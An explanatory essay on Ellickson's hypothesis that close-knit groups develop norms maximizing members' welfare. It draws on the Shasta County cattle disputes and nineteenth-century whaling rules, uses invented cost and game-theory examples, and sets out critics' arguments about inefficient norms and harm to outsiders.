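# The Welfare-Maximizing Norms Hypothesis and How Close-Knit Groups Treat Outsiders

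## What Ellickson's hypothesis says

The welfare-maximizing norms hypothesis holds that the informal rules a close-knit group develops for its members' everyday dealings with one another tend to leave those members, in total, as well off as possible. A group is close-knit when its members have continuing relationships, informal power is widely spread among them, and information about conduct circulates easily. Robert Ellickson, an American professor of property law, developed the hypothesis during the 1980s and gave it its best-known form in his 1991 book *Order Without Law*. His main example is a community of rural landowners in California.

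The hypothesis belongs to law and economics, a school of legal scholars who study rules through the incentives they create. Many of them assumed that the state is the source of everyone's rights, but Ellickson thought this was wrong about a large part of ordinary life.

### Norms, laws and habits

A norm is an informal rule of conduct that people other than state officials enforce through social sanctions, such as gossip or a refusal to help. In *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, Posner and Rasmusen similarly define a norm as a social rule that does not depend on government to announce or enforce it, such as table manners. Ellickson uses "law" to mean the rules that governments enforce.

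Some of his readers dislike that line between law and informal rules. Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, objects that it reduces law to what lawyers know, when the county, the parcels and the owners in Ellickson's story are all partly created by law. DBx (2022), a blogger at Cafe Hayek, would call the informal rules law, of a kind that evolved without a legislature, but this disagreement is mostly about a word. Brigham's objection is more substantial, because rules about straying cattle presuppose that somebody owns the field.

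Habit is harder to separate from norms. McAdams and Rasmusen (2003), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, note that Ellickson recognized two senses of "norm": what people normally do, and what they should do to avoid punishment. They give the example of a group whose members mostly eat spinach ice cream. If they eat it because they like it, they share a taste. There is a norm only if they also think that people ought to eat it. McAdams and Rasmusen use "convention" for a regularity that self-interest alone sustains, such as driving on the same side of the road as everyone else. They add that conventions often become norms, since people soon come to think that a driver on the wrong side is wicked as well as foolish. Ellickson's test relies more on observable behavior, since he says the best evidence that a rule is in force is that people routinely punish those they catch breaking it.

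### The Shasta County study

Ellickson came to norms through the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 example of a rancher whose cattle stray into a neighbouring farmer's crops. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would agree on the same herds and fences whichever of them the law made responsible for the damage. The law would affect who paid whom, but not how the land was used. Ellickson studied real disputes of this kind in Shasta County, in northern California. In the county's "open range", a cattle owner is generally not liable for damage that his animals do by accident on unfenced land, but in "closed range" he is liable even if he was careful. Since 1945 the county's elected board has had the power to close the range area by area, and it has done so dozens of times. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson 1986) draws on 73 interviews with landowners, officials, lawyers, insurance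 adjusters and others, checked against court records and aerial photographs.

Ellickson found that the legal status of the land made no difference to how neighbours settled a trespass. In open and closed range alike, nearly everyone believed that an owner is responsible for his animals. A landowner who found a stray telephoned its owner, who fetched it and apologized, and both overlooked small losses. The outcome matched Coase's story, but the neighbours reached it by ignoring the law rather than bargaining around it. Learning and enforcing the law cost more than the grass was worth, and Ellickson met nobody, lawyers included, with a complete working knowledge of it. Owners who kept letting their cattle stray faced gossip, then the herding of their animals to an inconvenient spot, then threats to kill the animals. Six landowners volunteered that they had made such threats, and Ellickson learned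 of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. Some victims, mostly owners of small holdings with little rural experience, complained to county officials. Claims for money were rare, and in most years nobody filed a private suit over damage by stray livestock. Other residents called the few who turned to attorneys "bad apples" and "odd ducks".

Coase knew that real bargaining is costly, but Ellickson faults him for assuming that people learn and enforce their legal rights without effort, and face costs only when they start to bargain. Caplan (1992) quotes this passage of the book in a review.

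Norms in Shasta County also covered punishment. Residents approved of responses just severe enough to get even, and thought it fair to treat an animal roughly only after milder steps had failed. Ellickson sorts norms into five kinds. *Substantive* norms cover the conduct itself (keep your cattle in), and *remedial* norms cover the penalty. *Procedural* norms deal with how people gather and pass on information, *constitutive* norms with members' obligations to sustain the group, and *controller-selecting* norms with who should enforce the rules. The strong local feeling against lawsuits is a controller-selecting norm.

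### Wealth in 1989, welfare in 1991

Ellickson ended the cattle article by promising a theory. He gave its first developed statement in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989), using the customs of whalers as evidence. He proposed that people in a close-knit group tend to develop norms for ordinary problems that maximize the members' joint wealth. His 1991 book replaced wealth with welfare, so the hypothesis became that members develop norms that maximize the total welfare they get from their everyday dealings with one another. Both versions are factual claims about a tendency, not moral endorsements of whatever a group does.

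Wealth covers things with a price or something close to one, such as hay, fence wire and hours of work. Welfare is how well off people are, which also depends on their reputation, their relations with neighbours and their security against a bad year. Ellickson reports that in Shasta County, if your goat eats your neighbour's tomatoes, the neighbourly thing is to help replant them, and offering cash would seem cold. Cash and replanting of equal value count the same as wealth, but their different effects on welfare can explain why people care which one they get.

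The two words also differ in meaning when risk is involved. In *Property in Land* (1993), Ellickson concedes that when a group uses its land rules to spread risk, it is strictly speaking maximizing its members' utility, meaning their wellbeing with their dislike of risk taken into account, so counting costs alone is not enough. A village that fears hunger might sensibly keep a rule that shares good and bad harvests among families, even if the rule makes the average harvest a little smaller.

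Welfare is a broader term than wealth but is harder to observe, so it is easier to find a benefit after the fact that makes any surviving norm look optimal. Ellickson reduces this problem, but doesn't eliminate it, by counting "objective" values, meaning market prices or their equivalents, and leaving out what a thing is privately worth to its owner. He does this because third parties who make rules have nothing better to go on. Both the wealth and welfare versions of the hypothesis count only the welfare of the group's members.

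### The conditions

Ellickson limits his prediction of good norms to close-knit groups, meaning those with continuing relationships, widely spread informal power and good information. He also limits it to everyday matters and assumes that certain basic rights are already in place.

**Continuing relationships.** Landowners in Shasta County deal with each other over water, controlled burns, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, and most expect to keep doing so far into the future. They keep a rough mental account of who owes whom. A farmer who has lost grass to a rancher's cattle may still consider the two of them even if he owes the rancher something over water. One resident lost six or seven tons of baled hay, which he valued at $300 to $500, to the cattle of a large operator whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. He turned down Ellis's offer of replacement hay, partly because he blamed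 himself for stacking the bales on unfenced land and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt, which would be useful only if the two dealt with each other again.

**Informal power must be widely spread**, meaning that members can all make life better or worse for one another. Ellickson doesn't predict efficiency where a government makes rules for its subjects or a strong group overpowers a weak one, because the people who make the rules are not closely knit with the people who must obey them. The economist Harold Demsetz, by contrast, expected property arrangements in all societies to become efficient. Ellickson says that slavery and Stalin's dispossession of Ukrainian farmers are problems for Demsetz's theory but not for his own. That is true, but it makes his hypothesis much narrower, since it applies only among people who have power over one another.

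Members need **good information** about how the others have behaved, recently and in the past, because nobody can punish a wrong they have not heard of. Residents of the Oak Run district of Shasta County got this information through gossip. One who had also lived in a big-city suburb said that people in Oak Run "gossip all the time". Information is not sufficient by itself, though. Everyone knew about Ellis's loose cattle, but Ellis did not care what they thought. In *Beastly Neighbors*, a 1993 review of the book, the anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson finds the evidence on who heard what rather thin, and doubts that the residents were one close-knit group at all.

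The 1989 wording refers to "low-level" rules for everyday problems, such as a stray cow or a shared fence. Informal pressure works poorly for problems that need expert knowledge and central record-keeping. For example, setting a sustainable quota for a fishery requires understanding how the animals breed and monitoring catches across the world. Ellickson thinks a trade association or a legal system would likely do that better.

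The hypothesis assumes that **foundational rules** are already in place. These are the basic protections of person and property, such as rules against murder and enslavement. Ellickson's 1993 list has three entitlements: people own their bodies and their labour, they own what they make by hand, and they may transfer what they own. He puts these rules first because showing that a norm minimizes costs requires values for those costs. Values come from markets and other exchanges, and people must own something before they can exchange it. If it is unsettled whether a labourer's day belongs to him or to a master, there is no way to say what a day of his work costs or who bears that cost, so using costs to decide who should own the day would be circular.

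So the hypothesis cannot justify the starting distribution of rights, and Ellickson does not use it for that. Yngvesson thinks it is artificial to separate basic entitlements from norms, because people produce both in the same daily struggles, such as the fights over closing the range in Shasta County. She seems right about range law, which residents lobbied to change. Her point is weaker for the protection of life and limb, which nobody in the cattle disputes was trying to renegotiate.

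### The cost formula

A norm is wealth-maximizing, in the 1989 definition, when it minimizes the sum of two kinds of cost to the members:

$$C(n) = T(n) + D(n)$$

Here $T(n)$ is the members' total transaction costs under norm $n$, and $D(n)$ is their total deadweight losses. *Transaction costs* are the costs of reaching, applying and enforcing an arrangement, including disputes. A *deadweight loss* is value people lose because a mutually beneficial action or exchange did not happen.

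In an invented example, a rancher could spend $60 to mend a gap in a fence and save $100 of a farmer's corn. If he leaves the gap, the two are together $40 poorer than they could have been, and the deadweight loss is that $40, not the $100 of eaten corn. If the repair cost $150, leaving the gap would be better for the two of them jointly, and there would be no deadweight loss, although the farmer would still lose the corn. The formula includes only deadweight loss and the cost of avoiding it, not all harm to a neighbour.

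Now compare three possible norms for the $60 repair, assuming that the two do not manage to bargain their way to it:

| Possible norm | Transaction costs | Deadweight losses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each landowner bears whatever strays do to him | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| The cattle owner pays for all damage, at a value the two work out each time | $70 | $0 | $70 |
| The cattle owner keeps his animals in, and neighbours overlook small losses | $10 | $5 | $15 |

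Under a rule of exact compensation, the fence gets mended, but arguments use up the gain. If each landowner bears his own losses, there is no argument, but the gap remains. The rule with the lowest combined losses from gaps and arguments is roughly the one Ellickson found in Shasta County. He thinks this tension is general. Simple rules are easy to apply but sometimes give people the wrong incentive, while standards that weigh each case give better incentives but start more quarrels.

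Nobody in a real group has figures like these. Ellickson admits that both the people who make the norms and the scholar who studies them have only fuzzy information about costs. The formula will seldom pick out one norm in advance, but he thinks it can rule out a large set of bad ones. He also grants that an explanation constructed after the fact can be too neat, and that successful predictions would be stronger evidence.

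### Good for whom?

Ellickson claims only that norms tend to be good for the members in total, not that they are good for each member or for everyone they affect.

Under a norm that the rancher must mend the fence, he is $60 worse off and the farmer is $100 better off, so the members gain $40 in total. Economists call a change with no losers a Pareto improvement, which Glick and Lozada describe as "win-win". This norm is not one, because the rancher loses. A change passes the looser test associated with the economists Kaldor and Hicks if the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Ellickson's standard is of this looser kind, but it counts only members' gains and losses.

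Over many dealings, the results for the group as a whole and for each member may converge. Most people in Shasta County expected to be the victim in some trespasses and the culprit in others, and one landowner told Ellickson, "I figure it will balance out in the long run." This expectation depends on people alternating between the two roles, and Ellickson recognizes that a farmer with no cattle cannot count on it. He relies instead on the mental account and on his right under local norms to even it up when it gets too far out of balance.

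The gap can be even wider when everyone affected is counted. Suppose the mended fence diverts the herd onto an outsider's land and costs him $90. The members are still $40 better off, but the members and the outsider together are $50 worse off. The norm remains a success in Ellickson's terms because neither $T$ nor $D$ includes the outsider's loss. He ends his 1989 essay by warning that norms that enrich a group may harm outsiders more than they benefit members.

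Restatements of the hypothesis sometimes obscure the fact that it considers only the welfare of group members. Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, gives a well-known version in which efficient norms emerge among well-informed and similarly endowed people whose cooperation "does not produce negative externalities", meaning that it does not harm outsiders. Under that condition, a norm that benefits the members in total also benefits everyone it affects in total, because no outsider loses by it. Ellickson's formula has no such condition, so a group can satisfy it completely while its members gain by harming outsiders.

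## How a group might arrive at such norms, and how it can fail

Members of a close-knit group do not deliberately minimize $T + D$. For the hypothesis to hold, people who mostly look after themselves have to arrive at norms that suit the members as a whole, without anyone planning it. Several of Ellickson's critics doubt that they will, even when a norm affects nobody outside the group.

### From single quarrels to a rule

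Legislators write a rule first and officials apply it afterwards. Norms usually form less deliberately. Posner thinks that people who see some piece of conduct approve or disapprove of it more or less spontaneously, and then reward, punish or ignore the person responsible. They may describe their reactions as a rule, at the time or later, but Posner thinks that this is different from applying a rule that already existed. Combined with what Ellickson saw in Shasta County, this gives a process with four steps:

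1. The same people run into the same problem again and again, so each has a reason to care how the others will behave next time.
2. They see what a neighbour does, or hear about it from someone who did.
3. They react, mildly at first and more harshly if that fails.
4. They copy conduct that earns approval and causes little trouble, and drop responses that start expensive quarrels.

The costs in Ellickson's formula matter most when people copy and revise rules. If a rule leads to long arguments or leaves useful work undone, the members who bear those costs have a reason to react differently next time.

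Punishment is hard to explain because it takes time and goodwill, and a bystander who has lost nothing could leave it to the victim. McAdams and Rasmusen describe one answer, which is that people want the esteem of others for its own sake. A norm can then arise if most members approve or disapprove of some act, others may well find out who does it, and nearly everyone knows this. Disapproval takes little effort, since a bystander only has to think less of the offender.

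Game theorists can explain why members enforce norms without assuming that they want esteem. Under tit-for-tat, each player repeats the other's last move, so only the victim of a wrong retaliates. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2003), in *Norms, Repeated Games, and the Role of Law*, prefer a strategy they call "defect-for-deviate". Members refuse to cooperate with anyone who has broken the rule, and failing to punish a rule-breaker also counts as breaking it, so bystanders punish to avoid being punished themselves. Bendor and Swistak, in *The Evolution of Norms*, also show how the choices of people who are only partly rational can produce norms of punishing wrongs done to others.

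Defect-for-deviate works only if members know who broke the rule and who failed to punish the violation. A close-knit group has that knowledge, so it can largely solve the bystander problem. Mahoney and Sanchirico still question one of the theory's assumptions, that members keep believing everyone follows the strategy even after they have seen someone abandon it. They conclude that law is needed to sustain cooperation as well as to start it.

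### The whalers' rules

Ellickson tested the hypothesis on the rules whalers used to decide who owned a whale. In the later nineteenth century, one whale could be worth more than $2,000, roughly three times what an average American family earned in a year. Ships often hunted close together, so one crew might harpoon a whale, lose it, and find that another crew had killed it. Yet American whalers went more than a century without a reported lawsuit over who owned a whale at sea.

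Whalers were close-knit despite being so scattered. The American captains came from a few small ports, and Nantucket, the most important of them for a long time, was an island where most people were related. By 1812, 149 Nantucketers had commanded British whaling ships. Whaling ships that met at sea often stopped for a "gam", a visit of several hours in which the officers swapped news and letters. A captain who took another man's whale in the Pacific could therefore expect people at home to hear about it.

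The simplest rule would give the whale to whoever holds the carcass. If one ship had a wounded whale on a line, a second ship could attach a stronger line and pull it away. Nobody would need to argue about ownership, so transaction costs would be close to zero. But each crew would do better to wait while another did the dangerous work, and many whales would escape because nobody struck first. This would be a large deadweight loss, and whalers never used the rule. Ellickson also found no whalers using a rule at the other extreme, which would give the whale to the first crew with a "reasonable prospect" of catching it. That rule would reward early effort, but crews would keep quarreling over what was reasonable.

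British whalers off Greenland used the *fast-fish* rule, under which a crew owned a whale for as long as a line or something similar fastened it to their boat or ship. If the whale broke free, anyone could take it. The rule was clear because it was usually obvious whether a whale was fastened. It also gave good incentives in Greenland, where crews hunted right whales, which were slow, fairly docile and seldom broke the line. Right whales often sink when they die, which forced the crew to cut the line, and float up again days later. By then the crew might be far away, and the rule let whoever found the carcass use it.

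Sperm whales are faster, dive deeper and fight back, so a crew was more likely to lose the line or have to cut it to save the boat. Instead of tying the line to the boat, some New England crews tied it to a *drogue*, a float that tired the whale and marked where it was. Under the fast-fish rule, these crews would have had no claim to a whale they had done most of the work to catch. Sperm whales also swim in schools, so crews did better to strike many of them quickly without stopping to secure each one. American whalers who hunted sperm whales tended to adopt the rule that *iron holds the whale*, which gave the first crew to plant a harpoon the exclusive right to the animal while they stayed in fresh pursuit. In some places they also had to claim it before another crew began stripping the blubber.

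Crews could argue about whether a pursuit was still fresh, so this rule had higher transaction costs than the fast-fish rule. Ellickson argues that Americans accepted the extra arguments because the better incentives outweighed them, which was not the case in Greenland. Around the Galápagos Islands, whalers split a whale equally between the crew that had attached a drogue and the ship that took it. The first ship to find a school could then harpoon as many whales as possible and leave the killing to later arrivals. An equal split ignores who did more of the work, but it is easy to calculate.

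The hypothesis may fit the whaling norms too neatly, a risk Ellickson concedes for any explanation made after the event. By his reasoning, whalers should perhaps have used one rule for right whales and another for sperm whales, even in the same waters, but the rule varied by fishery instead. He suggests that a rule for each species would have been too complicated, and that a ship had to keep its boats armed for whichever species it met. Both suggestions are plausible, but the hypothesis is hard to refute if its defenders can add such reasons whenever a norm doesn't fit.

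Ellickson says an analyst could confidently have ruled out "possession decides", "the first boat in the water" and "a reasonable prospect of capture" as whaling rules. The historian John Bockstoce reports an informal agreement among western Arctic crews that whoever launched a boat first could hunt the whale undisturbed, though crews often broke it when whales were scarce. If Bockstoce is right, Ellickson was wrong to rule out "the first boat in the water". Ellickson thinks the evidence for the agreement is thin, because it seems to rest on an old man's memory of a voyage he made at fifteen. The rules whalers did adopt also have a rival explanation. Rewarding the first harpoon favors the most skilled crews, so the same rules might have emerged if the leading captains had got their way.

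Historians dispute some of the other examples too. Ellickson cites John Umbeck's work on mining claims in the California gold rush as a classic account of property rights emerging without a state. But von Wangenheim, in *Evolutionary Law and Economics*, reports that Karen Clay and Gavin Wright argue that the miners' codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers as with those of claim-holders, and that the result was chronic insecurity and litigation.

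### Where do the norms come from?

In *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of Ellickson's 1991 book for *Reason* magazine, David Friedman objects that Ellickson never explains where norms come from or why they tend to be efficient. Well-designed rules suggest a designer, but nobody designed the rules about straying cattle. Norms might instead evolve, as societies with better norms conquer or absorb the others, or the others copy them. But this should take centuries, and whalers seem to have changed their rules quickly when they began hunting a different species.

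Friedman conjectures that norms evolve among much smaller groups. Two captains can agree on a rule for contested whales and benefit from it whenever they meet, whatever others do. Small groups with a good rule prosper and recruit members, other groups imitate them, and groups with similar rules merge because each then gets the same benefit on a larger scale. Eventually the rule may cover a whole society.

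If norms spread this way, a norm that is useful only when everyone follows it will not arise, however efficient it would be. Friedman says this is why whalers had rules for sharing out whales but none for limiting the catch. Ellickson's hypothesis, which is based only on a norm's costs and benefits, makes no such exception. But Ellickson explains the missing catch limit differently, saying that informal groups lack the expertise to set quotas, so the whaling example doesn't show which of them is right. A fairer test would be whether groups develop a norm that is simple to work out but worthless until everyone adopts it.

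Posner distinguishes three ways of judging whether a rule is efficient. We can show that rational people chose it under conditions in which they would choose well, that it would survive a competition that tends to select efficient rules, or that it looks like the rule that would be efficient in an economic model. The whaling evidence is of the third kind. Friedman's story, if true, would provide the competition needed for the second.

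Posner thinks that the norms of close-knit groups are likely to be inefficient under many plausible conditions, by which he means that members fail to get all they could out of acting together. He blames poor information, strategic behaviour and moral tradition. Cattle owners can illustrate all three:

- A farmer may be unable to tell whether a fence broke through neglect or in a storm. If neighbours punish the damage they can see, careful owners with bad luck fare no better than careless ones.
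- Everyone might gain from a better rule about fences, but whoever proposes it will annoy people who like the old one. Each member waits for somebody else to do it, or holds out for a version that favours him (which is easier for members with more bargaining power).
- People may go on thinking it wrong to let cattle roam long after the last crops have gone.

Good gossip reduces the information problem, though it can't reveal what nobody saw. Moral tradition is harder to overcome. McAdams and Rasmusen summarize an argument by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that adults teach many norms to children and back them with guilt. Such norms have to be simple ("never break a promise") and are slow to change when conditions do. Close ties don't speed up this change, and may slow it if the people who taught the norms still live nearby.

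Posner also compares norms with legislation. A small number of politicians who meet regularly can change a statute, whereas a norm changes only when many people start to react differently, barely noticing that they are making rules. Everyone who lives under a norm helps make it, but Posner argues that legislatures and courts often do better. McAdams and Rasmusen caution that when a norm is inefficient, a law may be inefficient too.

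### The norm that spreads best

Competition between norms can select an inefficient one even when people have perfect information and no moral attachment to old rules. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2001) show this in *Competing norms and social evolution* using evolutionary game theory, which studies how a behavior spreads when it does well against what others are currently doing. They find that evolution leads away from efficiency in many games that describe basic situations in property, tort and contract.

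A game with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Two neighbours can each either work on a shared boundary fence or put up a small fence around their own garden. The shared fence is useful only if both work on it. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the person choosing the row.

| | Neighbour works on the shared fence | Neighbour fences own garden |
|---|---|---|
| **Work on the shared fence** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
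| **Fence own garden** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both ways of living are stable. If everyone works on shared fences, a member who switches gets 3 instead of 4, and if everyone fences gardens, a member who switches gets 0 instead of 3. Shared fences are better for everybody. But suppose that a fraction $p$ of the members choose shared fences and neighbours pair up at random. Someone who chooses the shared fence can expect $4p$, while a garden fence always yields 3. The shared fence is the better choice only if

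$$4p > 3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

If 70% of the members start out cooperating, each cooperator earns 2.8 on average and sees garden-fencers earning 3. Cooperation then breaks down, even though everyone would have done better if all had cooperated.

Mistakes make a group more likely to end up with the worse norm. Suppose each member of a group of 20 has a one-in-ten chance each season of doing the opposite of what the norm requires. Six mistakes in the same season are enough to tip the group from shared fences to garden fences, which happens about once in 90 seasons. Tipping it back takes sixteen mistakes in the same season, which would happen about once in three trillion seasons. In the long run, the group will therefore almost always follow the worse norm, garden fences. That norm spreads better because it is safe to follow when you don't know what others will do.

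Not every game has this trap. McAdams and Rasmusen use one in which two drivers get 7 each if both keep right, 6 each if both keep left, and nothing if they fail to match. Keeping right is then the better choice when $7p > 6(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of drivers who keep right, or once about 46% of them do. The better convention is therefore also the easier one to reach. *Social Coordination and Social Change* treats the choice of social rules as a pure coordination problem of this kind. In its model, people usually respond as well as they can to what others do, but they adjust slowly and sometimes make mistakes. Over the long run they settle on rules that are efficient and fairly even-handed. So the optimists and the pessimists disagree partly about which game people are playing. Many of the norms that interest Ellickson look more like the fence example than the driving one, since a captain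 who respects other crews' harpoons when nobody respects his will lose whales.

Close-knit groups can change the payoffs of the game because their members keep track of what they owe each other. Suppose that a neighbour who leaves you to work alone on the shared fence then owes you a favour worth 2. You now get 2 instead of 0, and he gets 1 instead of 3. The shared fence becomes the better choice once a quarter of the members choose it, instead of three-quarters. This advantage of continuing relationships exists only if the group already agrees that the deserter owes something.

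Groups may also be more likely to arrive at such norms when members watch the same few people they deal with. In *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions Under Local Interactions and Imitation*, Ille modelled players on a grid who copy the most successful person they can see. When players watch only the few people they deal with, the convention with the higher payoff tends to win, even if it is riskier. This happens because cooperators who live side by side do well, and the people who can see this copy them.

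*Simple Games in a Complex World* (Picker 1997) reports more mixed results. Picker simulated large numbers of neighbours choosing between two norms. When both norms were present from the start, the neighbours usually settled on the one that was better for everyone. But when the better norm was introduced after the worse one was established, the worse one was likely to survive. Picker suggests introducing the new norm in clusters of neighbours, from which it might spread. Little is lost if it fails to catch on. A close-knit group has no special protection against an established bad norm, because the members who would have to switch also punish anyone who does.

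### Enforcing what most members dislike

The members described so far acted on their own preferences, but *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy, 2005) models a group whose members enforce a norm that most of them oppose. The title comes from Hans Christian Andersen's story in which everyone praises clothes that nobody can see.

Each member of the simulated group decides whether to comply with the norm and whether to press others to comply. A few true believers strongly support the norm, while everyone else privately but weakly opposes it. These opponents comply if the people around them apply enough pressure. Under somewhat more pressure, they begin to enforce the norm themselves, as someone might to prove that their compliance is sincere. Their neighbours then come under pressure too.

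The norm can spread if people see only their immediate neighbours, but not if everyone interacts with everyone, because a handful of believers is then too small a share of the group to influence anyone. Ten believers are only 1% of a group of 1,000, but if three of them are among one person's eight neighbours, they are more than a third of the people that person sees. Centola and his colleagues also found that adding a few ties between distant parts of the group can prevent the norm from spreading, because people then see beyond their own neighbourhood.

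Ellickson's conditions offer limited help here. He requires good information about conduct, which everyone in this model already has, but members don't know what the others privately think. Gossip reveals little about private opinions when people who criticize the norm are punished. A group small enough for all its members to deal with one another should avoid this failure, at least in the model, but in a larger group made up of tight local circles, close ties can make it worse.

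*Norms of Cooperation* (Bicchieri 1990) describes a code of honour under which a wronged family had to take revenge. Compensation in money might have spared lives, but nobody would have accepted it, so nobody thought of offering it. People could admire a man who took revenge without thinking the code was sensible. Even somebody who thought it unjust had a reason to comply, because nobody wants to be the first to risk disapproval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, Bicchieri has since argued that a norm dies out only if it is inefficient, but that inefficiency alone is not enough.

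Members can also be wrong about how a norm affects them. Mengesha (2025), in *Cognitive Biases and the Evolutionary Origins of Zero-Sum Norms*, models people who misjudge the payoffs of their dealings, and finds that this can help keep a society on norms that treat one person's gain as another's loss. Gossip won't correct an error that everyone shares. It may even spread one, because people who see others make a choice reasonably assume they had information, and may then ignore their own evidence.

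### Replies from Ellickson and Cooter

In *The Market for Social Norms* (2001), Ellickson supplied much of what Friedman had found missing. He describes a market in which some people offer new norms and the rest of the group reward them with esteem. Change usually begins when a new technology, a shift in prices or a change in membership makes the old norm more burdensome. The first to act are those who stand to gain more than others, see the problem sooner or are better at persuading. Onlookers admire those whose proposals seem good for the group, and others follow. Onlookers with no stake in a particular quarrel have little reason to take either side, so they should tend to approve of rules that help members in general.

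This is a good answer to the worry that everyone will wait for someone else to go first, because pioneers are rewarded. A close-knit group can easily reward them because people will know who they were. It is a weaker answer to the other objections. Onlookers reward what they already think is right, so a reformer who attacks a moral tradition may get contempt instead of esteem. In the emperor's dilemma, onlookers would privately welcome a reformer but hide this to look loyal.

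Robert Cooter, another law-and-economics scholar, bases his optimism on merchants, who developed rules for their contracts without a common state to enforce them. According to von Wangenheim, Cooter thinks courts should adopt such groups' norms as law only if the group generally accepts them, they do not extract wealth from outsiders, and evolution has not locked the group into an inefficient rule. With the last condition, Cooter concedes much of what Mahoney and Sanchirico argue. Von Wangenheim adds that a court able to recognize an inefficient rule would not need norms to guide it. Jody Kraus, a legal scholar, doubts that commercial norms can always keep up with technology. If they can't, they will be out of date even if they are improving.

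Neither reply helps once a group stops being close-knit. American whaling began to decline in the 1850s, and the Civil War then devastated it. All five reported American lawsuits over the ownership of whales at sea arose from one fishing ground, the Sea of Okhotsk, and nearly all concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862. Ellickson suggests that whalers who expected few future dealings had little to lose by cheating. In two of the five cases, both sides came from the same port, New Bedford. Von Wangenheim recounts a similar case from Karen Clay's research. Merchants in Mexican California had enforced long-distance contracts by jointly punishing anyone who broke them. Then the Gold Rush brought new merchants and cut into demand, the ties within the group weakened, and the arrangement collapsed.

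## Who is counted, and what falls on those who are not

The failures described so far hurt a group's own members. Ellickson's hypothesis covers only members' gains and losses, so norms that serve members as well as possible can still do more harm than good once outsiders are included. His prediction also depends on who the members are, and his critics doubt that he settled this even for Shasta County.

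### A sum over members

Let $G$ be the set of members, and let $w_i(n)$ be the welfare that person $i$ gets from everyday dealings under norm $n$. In these terms, Ellickson's 1991 claim is that a close-knit group tends to adopt the norm with the largest value of

$$W_G(n) = \sum_{i \in G} w_i(n).$$

Under the hypothesis, a gain counts the same whichever member receives it. *Among the Tribes of Shasta County* (1993), a review essay on the book, notes that Ellickson assumes concerns about distribution do not affect the content of norms.

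Suppose ten members can choose between two norms that also affect five outsiders. The numbers are invented.

| | Each member | Each outsider | Ten members | Five outsiders | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Norm A** | 10 | −2 | 100 | −10 | 90 |
| **Norm B** | 12 | −10 | 120 | −50 | 70 |

The members do better under norm B, 120 to 100, so Ellickson would expect them to adopt it. Norm A is better when everybody is counted, 90 to 70. If the group moves from A to B, its members gain 20 and the outsiders lose 40. This can happen even if nobody in the group is spiteful or misinformed.

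Now let some of the outsiders join the group, and suppose that joining doesn't change what each norm does to them. If $k$ of them join, the members' total is $100 - 2k$ under norm A and $120 - 10k$ under norm B. Norm A is better for the enlarged group when

$$100 - 2k > 120 - 10k, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k > 2.5.$$

With two recruits, the group should still choose norm B (100 against 96). With three, it should choose norm A (94 against 90). The effects of the two norms are the same as before, and the prediction reverses only because three outsiders are now counted as members.

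The hypothesis is hard to refute if the investigator can decide who belongs to the group after seeing which norm it follows. He can say that the group was the original ten if he finds norm B, or all fifteen if he finds norm A. Defining a member as anyone whose welfare the norms take into account would be even worse, because the norms would then serve the members by definition.

Ellickson can avoid this problem because an investigator can check his three conditions for a close-knit group without looking at the norms. The test works only if the investigator determines who belongs to the group first. If the investigator finds that the ten people are close-knit and the five are not, and then sees the ten adopt norm A, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

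The period, like the membership, can be stretched. If neighbours' accounts with each other don't balance, a defender of the hypothesis can propose a longer period over which they might, perhaps even several generations. *Among the Tribes of Shasta County* points out that this begins to look circular, since the investigator assumes that people are rational and keeps looking until the facts fit that assumption.

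### Who belonged in Shasta County?

Yngvesson asks whether Ellickson's close-knit group consisted of all the ranchers, only the traditional ones, the ranchers and their neighbours who owned "ranchettes", or everybody who had anything to do with stray cattle. Ranchettes were plots too small to live off. Most of their owners were retired people or younger migrants from California's cities. Some lived in mobile homes, and few earned much from farming. Many ranching families, by contrast, had been in the county for generations, and a large ranch could be worth more than a million dollars.

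Ellickson counts ranchers and ranchette owners as members of one group, though he concedes that the ranchette owners had less power. Yngvesson thinks this concession undermines his claim. Few ranchette owners had lived there long enough to organize their neighbours. They could not easily recruit ranchers either, because even those who fenced in their herds tended to side with other ranchers when a political fight threatened to increase cattle owners' liability. County officials had dealt with the ranchers for years and partly depended on them for their jobs. The state legislature had long favoured people who let their cattle roam.

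Neighbours in Shasta County were expected to overlook small losses. Two ranchers can both expect to benefit from this norm, but a retired couple with a vegetable garden and no cattle will always be the ones overlooking the damage. It therefore matters whether ranchette owners like them were members of the group. If they were, their ruined vegetables count towards the group's total welfare, and the norm might still be the best one for the group as a whole. If they were outsiders, the ranchers saved themselves trouble by leaving the couple to bear the losses. Ellickson's interviews are compatible with both descriptions.

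Yngvesson also doubts that people who kept quiet about a loss were necessarily being neighbourly. Many courts treat threats and minor trespasses among neighbours as "garbage" cases, and dismiss them or send them to mediation. A civil suit could cost more than a poor ranchette owner might hope to win. Officials mostly discouraged complaints by citing the cattlemen's open-range rights. Someone who put up with the damage may have agreed with the norm or had no better option.

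Brigham reports from the book that insurers might receive fewer than ten claims a year from the county over trespassing animals, and that these usually involved newcomers. The adjusters could not recall a single claim by one traditional rancher against another in twenty years. The insurance records don't show why old and new residents differed. Newcomers may have claimed because gossip and favours didn't work for them, but Brigham suggests they may just have been used to places where people turn to officials more readily.

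Residents held a cattle owner responsible for his animals even in open range, where the law generally did not. This favours Ellickson's view that the ranchette owners counted for something, because ranchers making norms only for themselves could have told the newcomers to put up a fence, as the law allowed. The norm may have begun among ranchers, who also suffer from one another's strays, and benefited newcomers later, but it still gave the newcomers more protection than the law did.

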